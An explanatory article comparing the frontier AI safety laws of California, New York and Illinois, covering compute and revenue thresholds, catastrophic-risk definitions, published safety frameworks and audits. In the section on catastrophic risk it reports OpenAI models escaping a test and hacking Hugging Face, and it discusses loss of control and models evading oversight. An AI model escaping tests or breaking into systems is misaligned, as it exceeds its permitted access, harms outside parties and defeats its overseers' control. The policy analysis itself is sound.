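# State Laws on Frontier AI in the United States: Transparency, Published Safety Frameworks and Audits Compared

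## How three states came to regulate frontier AI before Congress did

Frontier AI laws put safety duties on the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. In the United States, only states have enacted them so far, and Congress has passed no general law on the subject. California enacted the first in September 2025, followed by New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. The three statutes share most of their wording. Each requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Developers must also publish a report with every new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only Illinois requires them to hire an outside auditor every year.

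Few companies can afford to train frontier AI models, and those companies sell the same models everywhere, so laws in only three states can affect the whole country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national compliance standard.

### Models, compute and state government

An AI model uses a vast set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights over a huge body of data, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train. The New York and Illinois laws explicitly count later rounds of training on top of an existing model towards the total.

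Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for their real concern, a model's capabilities. It appeals to them because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, traces the high American thresholds to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023.

In each of the three states, a bill must pass both chambers of the legislature, and the governor then signs or vetoes it. Under the frontier laws, the attorney general, who is the state's chief lawyer, sues companies for penalties. Companies send their reports to other agencies: the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in California, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in Illinois.

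These state laws depend on Congress not overriding them. Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law displaces any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar the states from regulating an entire subject. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it, so the states remained free to act.

### SB 1047 and the veto

The first serious attempt was much stricter than anything now in force. On 29 August 2024, the California Legislature gave final approval to State Senator Scott Wiener's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train, plus expensive modified versions of them.

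Before training started, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, and build the capability for a "full shutdown". This meant being able to stop the training run, the model itself and every derivative of the model that the developer controlled. The requirement would not have covered copies outside the developer's control, such as those downloaded after a company released its weights publicly. When deciding on a shutdown, the developer would also have had to consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure.

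Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation. This ban was the core of the bill, and none of the three enacted state laws contains one.

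SB 1047 would also have regulated companies that rent out computing power. The operator of a large computing cluster would have had to identify any customer using enough of it to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down that customer's machines promptly. The bill set the threshold for such a cluster at a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take a million seconds, or just under twelve days, so the threshold would have covered more or less any facility that could train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

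The bill would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and a signed compliance statement to the attorney general, and it would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. A state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year with the board's approval. Penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that only just qualified, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

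Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Its backers argued that someone had to act because Congress had stalled.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied stringent standards to even "the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the setting was high-risk or the data sensitive. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

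The first complaint was that the bill covered too few models, and the second was that it covered too many uses. Each is hard to reconcile with the law Newsom signed a year later, which keeps the 10^26 threshold and has no test for the setting in which a model operates. From the record, I think how heavy the bill's duties were mattered more to him than which models and uses it covered, regardless of the order in which the message raised these objections.

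Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

### From the California Report to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that his administration had enlisted leading figures in AI to advise it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. The result was the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025.

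People usually sum up the report's approach as "trust but verify". The state lets developers manage the risks of their own models, requires them to disclose how they do it, and enables others to check. According to CSIS, the report treats transparency as what makes research on frontier safety possible, and proposes that independent experts test models for performance, safety and vulnerabilities. The approach has a fairly clear appeal for a state government, because officials in Sacramento know less about these models than the people building them, and a disclosure rule takes less technical knowledge to write than a rule about which safeguards are adequate.

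Wiener's second bill, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, partly followed that advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. The new bill dropped the shutdown capability, the ban on risky releases, the duties on computing providers and the Board of Frontier Models. It mainly requires developers to disclose what they do about catastrophic risk, and then to do what they said. Its provisions for checking compliance are weaker, since legislators added an audit clause during drafting and later removed it.

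### New York signs one law and enacts another

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, and she attached a condition. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

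Hochul used a chapter amendment, an arrangement in which a New York governor agrees to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill making the changes the governor wants. Because the governor can otherwise veto the bill, this gives her something close to the power to edit it. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto RAISE or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then settled on a version that adopted much of the California text and kept several provisions of the original bill.

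The second bill, S 8828, passed the Assembly on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. It repealed and replaced the earlier article. Anyone looking up the RAISE Act needs the March 2026 text, because earlier descriptions may cover duties that no longer exist.

Commentators disagree about how much of New York's law survived. The New York Law Journal (2025) judged in December that the law went no further in substance than SB 53. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), which was based on the final text, found that the law tracks SB 53 closely but has "a few important" differences. Cooley's judgment looks right, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets up a dedicated office and charges the office's costs to the large developers. It also bars them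 from operating a frontier model in New York without first filing a statement that names their main owners.

The legislature's findings in the same text explain most clearly why a state would require something the big companies already do. The legislature found that major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them were providing consistent and sufficient information. On this view, the law's purpose is to hold all major developers to an existing practice.

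### Illinois, and the bills behind it

The template for these laws was settled by the time Illinois acted. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 3312, in February 2026, but the text that became law was in SB 315, which had sat in the Senate since January 2025 under the title "BUSINESS-TECH". LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that Edly-Allen filed the first floor amendment on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the amended bill 52-5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110-0 on 27 May. It had Republican sponsors in both chambers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in Chicago on 6 July, according to Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

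Votes like these would have been hard to imagine for SB 1047. They are more surprising because SB 315 is the strictest of the three laws. It copies the disclosure duties in the California and New York laws and adds a compulsory audit. SB 53 had left this "verify" part of the Californian idea optional.

Michigan (HB 4668) and Massachusetts (S 2630) also have bills of this type. A CSIS analysis running to June 2026 placed both in the earlier stages of discussion and described Michigan's as not close to final approval. Michigan's bill would require outside audits, as Illinois does, while the Massachusetts bill would only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

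Frontier AI bills are rare. According to CSIS, states have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years on a wide range of topics, but its comparison covers only six state frontier bills, including SB 1047. That list is incomplete. Illinois alone had at least three others in the same session, which bring the count to nine: SB 3312; Representative Daniel Didech's HB 4705, which combined frontier safety with child protection; and Representative Kimberly Du Buclet's HB 4799.

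### When the duties begin

Published summaries give different start dates for the Illinois law. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most provisions start in 2027, but according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), many of the substantive duties start in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine lists only the disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules for 2027, so a reader could think that incident reports aren't required until 2028.

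The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its safety framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date gets 90 days before the audit requirement applies. All other provisions begin in 2027, including the transparency report for each new model, the reporting of critical safety incidents, the regular summaries of risk from internal use, and the penalties.

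From 2027, Illinois requires a large developer to summarize in its transparency report the risk assessments it made under its safety framework, but does not require it to have a framework until 2028. This should matter little in practice, because the same companies already need one under California's law.

| Law | Signed | In force | Later phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Yearly state reports on incidents from 1 January 2027 |
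| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025; replacement text 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Yearly state reports from 1 January 2028 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Safety framework and yearly audit from 1 January 2028; first state report due by 1 January 2029 |

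## Which companies, models and harms the laws cover

The three laws apply to a company only if it has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. How many duties the company has then depends on its revenue, and most of those duties concern one category of harm, which the statutes call catastrophic risk. California wrote these definitions first, and New York and Illinois adopted both its compute and revenue thresholds.

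### The compute test

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or ...". A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system built only to forecast the weather therefore falls outside the law, however much compute its training uses.

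As in New York and Illinois, the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material ...". Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

Engineers usually estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short fragments of text it processes. For each token, running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the estimate counts only these "active" parameters.

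Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 4 percent below the threshold, so the model isn't a frontier model. If fine-tuning then adds 10 percent to the total, the count rises to about 1.06 × 10^26 and the laws cover the model. About 1.7 trillion more tokens of ordinary training would also have put it over the threshold.

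The formula works less well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates many attempted answers before it learns from them. Generating a token takes roughly a third of the operations that training on one does. SB 53 counts "computing for" reinforcement learning without specifying whether this includes generating the attempts. The natural reading is that it does, but a company close to the compute threshold would have a reason to argue otherwise.

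A frontier developer is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, using or intending to use that much compute. The law can therefore apply to a company from the first day of a training run, before it has a model to release.

This definition counts the compute that the developer itself used. A startup that downloads another company's frontier model and fine-tunes it with little compute therefore seems to stay outside the law, as the legislature presumably intended. But if one company publishes the weights of the 9.6 × 10^25 model and a second company adds the extra 10 percent, the resulting model is above the threshold even though neither company has used 10^26 operations. Under this wording, nobody owes the duties for that model.

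### The revenue test and the two classes of developer

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. Google DeepMind therefore counts all of Google's revenue, while a startup doesn't count the revenue of outside investors who don't control it.

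Late in the drafting, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid over-burdening smaller startups, and the final bill raised it to $500 million. But revenue can understate what a company can afford. A new laboratory could raise several billion dollars, train a frontier model before selling anything, and still fall below the threshold.

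Small frontier developers have some duties under SB 53. The statute requires every frontier developer to publish a basic transparency report and to report critical safety incidents, although CSIS describes the law as covering only models whose developers pass the revenue test. The basic report need only include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. SB 53 also forbids every frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

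Illinois divides the duties in much the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Duty | California (SB 53) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Reporting critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
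| Published safety framework | Large only | Large only, from 2028 |
| Risk assessments in the transparency report | Large only | Large only |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large only | Large only |
| Anonymous internal channel for staff | Large only | Large only |
| Disclosure statement and fee | No such duty | Large only |
| Yearly outside audit | No such duty | Large only, from 2028 |

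### Other ways to draw the line

Michigan's HB 4668 sets its threshold in dollars rather than computing operations. As CSIS describes the bill, it would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had also spent over $100 million on computing for its models in the previous twelve months. CSIS thinks the drafters had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 at a reported cost of only $6 million. Its final training run was cheap, but it followed hundreds of experiments, and a yearly total can include their cost. The 10^26 test counts the compute that went into one model and leaves out abandoned runs and the experiments through which the company learned how to train it.

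An early version of New York's RAISE Act tried to deal with DeepSeek differently. Its first tier, like SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. A second tier covered models made with at least $5 million of compute by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS objects that other techniques might also produce small but powerful models, which the second tier would not have covered. The final RAISE Act dropped both the cost test and the distillation tier.

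The European Union's thresholds are much lower. Under its AI Act, basic documentation and copyright duties apply to models from 10^23 operations. The heaviest duties, which are model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, apply from 10^25. The example model, at 9.6 × 10^25 operations, would therefore be subject to all of these duties in Europe but fall outside the American state laws. The European AI Office can also designate a model below 10^25 for the heaviest duties if it thinks the model poses a systemic risk.

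CSIS compared the European and American thresholds using a list of models kept by the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026 the list had three models above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the European threshold covers about six times as many models as the American one. But these are outsiders' estimates, and Anthropic has since given a reason to distrust them.

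### The threshold and the models of 2026

When SB 53 passed, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), from the law firm Orrick, warned of "scope creep", since better hardware and continued investment could push more models over the law's threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He adds that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

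The broad counting rule doesn't fix the problem with the threshold here, because Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning. backslashN (2026) noted this in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, based on a later clarification on Twitter.

Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer. Its revenue is far above $500 million, and "most" still allows for some models above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying in backslashN's thread, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed 10^26 operations, while several of its Opus models do not. One model is enough, because SB 53 covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and has no rule that ends that status.

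Some duties under SB 53 depend on the individual model. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models. The law only encourages incident reports for the developer's other foundation models. Anthropic could therefore release a Claude model that outperforms every covered model of 2025 without having to publish a transparency report, if the model fell outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

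The public may not notice much difference for now. The leading developers were publishing safety frameworks before any state required them, and Anthropic and OpenAI routinely publish system cards (long documents on a model's tests and risks) with their major releases. But the state loses the ability to require publication, so a company can shorten these documents or stop publishing them, perhaps just when a competitor is close behind or the test results are embarrassing.

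A developer's own framework might close part of this gap, though the argument that it doesn't seems stronger on the text of the statute. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to comply with its framework, and a company can write one that also covers its smaller models. The attorney general could then argue that the company's promises are binding for all of them. The company would reply that the statute defines a framework in terms of catastrophic risk, and catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, so the law doesn't cover promises about smaller models.

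Outsiders also can't easily tell which models the laws cover. SB 53 doesn't require transparency reports to include training compute, and Kaplan's disclosure was voluntary. Nesov earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models started at about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks several of them were below 10^26.

Part of his difficulty was the format of the numbers. Chips carry out 8-bit operations at least twice as fast as the more precise 16-bit kind, so an estimate based on chips and training time depends heavily on which kind the developer used. The statute counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so two companies could use the same chips for the same number of days and only one of them would exceed the threshold.

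The count of three models could be too high or too low. Some estimates on such lists are probably too high, but the list had no Claude model above the threshold, and Kaplan's wording suggests that Anthropic has trained at least one.

Starting in 2027, Illinois's emergency management agency must publish a list of the large developers that file a disclosure statement. The list will show which companies consider themselves covered, but not which of their models are covered.

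### Is compute still the right measure?

A compute threshold is easy to calculate in advance, and it spares companies that couldn't afford to train a dangerous model. Compute also still matters a great deal. Kaplan, whose figures are the best evidence against the threshold, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Better algorithms lower the compute needed for any given ability, but the legal threshold stays at 10^26 operations. Nesov's rough numbers illustrate this. If Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations, and the methods developed since then make training three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with about 10^26. The new model would be just as dangerous but right at the threshold. The threshold also excludes the compute a model uses while answering, so a developer can improve results by letting a model reason for longer without adding to the legal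 total.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The limits he proposes are voluntary, and no state law uses this measure. As a legal test, it would cover an efficient model that falls below a compute threshold. But, as Kaplan's article helps to explain, it leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer also can't be certain of the loss until it has trained the model.

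Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would again cover most of the missing models, but only until algorithms improve by another factor of ten. A longer-lasting fix would be to cover all of a company's important models if it has one frontier model or a large yearly computing budget. Michigan's bill does something like this with its $100 million test, but its $5 million floor for individual models seems low and would probably require reports on many minor ones.

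SB 53 has a slow procedure for revising its definitions. The California Department of Technology must recommend changes to all three definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold meets the first two criteria well but, after Anthropic's disclosure, meets the third rather badly.

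On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited public comments only until June 2026, six months before Kaplan's figures appeared. If the department relies mainly on those comments, its first recommendations will be out of date on the most important point.

Illinois will consider updates even later. Morrison Foerster notes that the state agency must recommend updates to the law in its yearly report, which starts in 2029. New York's yearly state reports begin in 2028 and will at least give its legislature a chance to revisit the law.

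California considered stronger powers. The yearly updates planned in SB 1047 would have taken effect by regulation, without a new statute. An early draft of SB 53 would have had the attorney general report to the legislature if smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, but covering them would still have required new legislation. The enacted text keeps only a finding that further legislation may one day be needed for such companies.

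The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53's limited scope but argues that the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" current. That now looks hard to do with yearly recommendations alone.

Governor Newsom's administration has proposed a much wider reach. In November 2026, it recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations address Newsom's 2024 complaint about smaller models, but the legislature would have to turn them into law.

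### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The risk can come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so an accident inside the company counts, and a disaster after someone steals the weights might too. Illinois uses essentially the same definition.

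The model must also cause the harm in one of the ways the statute lists. One is by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This applies even if a human is fully in charge and the model only gives advice.

Another is a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal group directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network and more than 50 patients die, this part of the definition doesn't apply, because humans supervised the model throughout. It probably does apply if the group gives an AI agent a target and leaves it to work alone. SB 1047 had no such condition for attacks on critical infrastructure, where only the damage mattered.

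The definition also covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", usually called loss of control. CSIS found that SB 53 was the first of the state bills to include this, and that New York, Illinois and Massachusetts followed. Earlier drafts of the state bills had required at least 100 deaths. California's SB 53 lowered the casualty figure to 50, which the other three states later adopted.

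The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Property includes intangible property, so the destruction of valuable data may count toward the $1 billion threshold, but a fall in the value of shares does not, however large.

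The single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up gradually. A model that helped to steal $1 million from each of 2,000 people in separate frauds would cause $2 billion of damage without meeting the definition. The definition also excludes political manipulation and discrimination. The EU's rules are broader. According to CSIS, the incidents they cover include violations of fundamental rights, serious harm to the environment and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The states have other laws for some of these problems, and the narrow definition helped the frontier bills pass.

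SB 53 also leaves out serious events that fall short of disaster. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). SB 53 didn't cover the hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Senator Wiener has called the narrower law a mistake. An AI system breaking into another company's computers is close to what legislators had in mind when they wrote about loss of control, but the definition of a catastrophe requires mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The definition of a critical safety incident is separate and slightly wider, though most of its parts also require death or injury.

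The compute test also limits the definition of catastrophic risk, because the definition covers only incidents "involving a frontier model". If a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations helped someone release a pathogen that killed thousands, this would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53's main chapter. The act's whistleblower chapter is broader, defining catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model of a frontier developer. It therefore protects an Anthropic safety employee who warns the attorney general about a model below the compute threshold, even though Anthropic would have had no duty to assess that model.

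## The published safety framework

The central duty in SB 53 is for each large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework for its frontier models. The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". It lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them.

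### What the company has to write

The California Legislature listed ten subjects that a company's framework must cover. The core of the list is a procedure for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The company must describe how it sets capability thresholds, the points at which a model can do something that might lead to a catastrophe, and how it tests whether a model has reached them. It must also describe which safeguards it applies depending on the test results, and how it reviews the results and the safeguards before it releases the model or uses it extensively inside the company.

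Suppose a company sets its threshold for biological weapons at a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. If a new model reaches that threshold, the framework might require filters that block dangerous questions, a test of the filters, and approval from a senior executive. SB 53 requires the company to explain how it approaches each of these steps, but the company decides where the threshold lies, how well the filters must work, and who has to approve the release.

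The company must also describe how it approaches "using third parties" to assess risks and safeguards. A company that uses very few outside testers could probably comply by saying so.

The framework must also cover how the company protects the weights of unreleased models from hackers and its own staff. It must explain how the company responds to critical safety incidents, governs itself internally, and uses national and international standards and industry best practices. It must also address the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the systems meant to oversee it.

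The company must also explain how it decides whether it has modified a model enough to need a new transparency report. Making that decision gives the company some control over how often it has to publish one.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't need the state's approval or have to announce the change in advance. A company could therefore loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that the old version would have held back, and publish the change on 31 March. The statute doesn't specify which version binds the company in between. The attorney general would have a decent argument for the old one, because the company must comply with a framework it has published.

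Companies may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Some redactions are clearly sensible, since an attacker could use a full account of what a filter fails to catch. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. But SB 53 doesn't require it to routinely show anyone the full text, so in practice nobody outside the company checks whether a redaction was necessary.

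### The wording in New York and Illinois

New York's law covers the same ten subjects. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" them, while the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company could describe its approach to outside testing in a sentence about valuing independent expertise, but to describe in detail how it handles that testing, it would presumably have to explain who tests its models, when, and what happens to the results.

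New York's new office can also adopt regulations to implement the act, so it could specify how much detail a framework needs. The act lets it consider adding publication requirements and requiring companies to send it their frameworks. In California, SB 53 lets Cal OES adopt regulations only to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own.

The Illinois General Assembly kept California's wording in SB 315 and gave the yearly auditor access to the unredacted framework. Most companies will probably write a single document for all three states. If they do, it will follow New York's stricter wording from January 2027.

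### Why the promises bind

Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety policy risked little more than bad publicity. Under SB 53, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can face a civil penalty, even if nobody was harmed and the developer had promised more than the state would have required.

A large developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it has followed its framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. If a company misreads its framework, skips a required test and then announces that it complied, this exception may excuse the announcement, but it does not cover skipping the test.

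Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* had argued for making it illegal to lie about compliance, partly so that enforcement would focus on "purposeful misconduct". SB 53 is stricter because a company can violate it through carelessness.

The weakness of this arrangement is that a vague promise is much easier to keep than a precise one. For example, two companies could build equally dangerous models but make different promises. Company A might promise not to release a model that raises beginners' success rate on a weapons-related laboratory test by more than 20 percentage points, unless its filters block at least 99 percent of dangerous requests. Company B might promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" to any model that gives beginners "significant" help.

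Both models raise the success rate from 30 to 55 percent, and both companies' filters block 98 percent of dangerous requests. If the companies release the models, Company A has broken its framework and Company B almost certainly hasn't, although the danger to the public is identical. Company B would still have a good defense if its filters blocked only 90 percent of dangerous requests. It would lack one only if it had applied no real safeguards, or ones that nobody could reasonably call appropriate.

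Company A's lawyers would probably recommend vaguer wording at the next yearly review, and SB 53 allows the change as long as the company publishes it with a justification. So the law gives companies a reason to promise less, and the most informative frameworks carry the most legal risk. It isn't clear that opposing pressures, such as New York's requirement for detail and the reputation a company gains from a serious policy, are strong enough to offset this.

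Anthropic has dealt with the problem by keeping two documents. In December 2025 it said that its new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework under SB 53, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It describes the voluntary policy as its view of what best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. This lets the company set ambitious goals without risking a penalty whenever it falls short, but the promises that go furthest are, by its own account, outside the document that the state can enforce.

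The attorney general might not accept that division. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, and the Responsible Scaling Policy also consists of written protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic would presumably reply that the law requires one published framework and that it has said which document that is. Either way, Anthropic would risk breaking the law if it misled the public about the voluntary policy, because the ban on false statements also covers statements about a developer's "management of catastrophic risk."

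### What the companies have published

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). By June 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published and updated frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year and covers nine companies, but not Microsoft. It found no published framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, though SB 53 requires one only from large frontier developers.

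The companies track somewhat different risks. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. OpenAI has a threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Google DeepMind has two thresholds for AI research and an exploratory one for harmful manipulation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

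Because the statutory definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most manipulation, Google DeepMind may have made a promise there that California can't enforce.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each type of risk. At "High", the company promises to put safeguards in place before it releases the model. At "Critical", it promises to halt development until it has suitable safeguards. The second commitment is stronger because a dangerous model can cause harm inside a company before anyone outside has access to it.

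Most of the thresholds are qualitative. In an older version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set the weapons threshold at a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. Competent testers could disagree about whether the same results showed significant help. OpenAI's thresholds are also mostly qualitative, although its Critical level for self-improvement has a more quantitative baseline.

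The companies have also made their commitments to pause more conditional. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's updated framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own.

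There is a reasonable argument for such conditions, since the world may be no safer if a careful company stops while a careless one carries on. But when every company's promise depends on what the others do, one company's decision to relax can release all of them.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

For its 2026 index, the institute collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey. Seven experts in AI and its governance then graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, the experts looked at how a company identifies, analyzes and responds to risks, and who is responsible.

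| Company | Grade for safety framework | Main criticism from reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Retreat from its commitment to pause on its own |
| OpenAI | C+ | Leadership can override the internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C | Unclear who has authority to decide; no audit mechanism |
| Meta | C- | Undisclosed thresholds; no board power over releases |
| xAI | D | No defined decision-maker or oversight body |
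| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | D- | No published framework |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F | No published framework |

The reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with definitions, risk tiers and a named officer responsible for it. They criticized companies across the industry for lacking numerical thresholds, which makes it hard for outsiders to know what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

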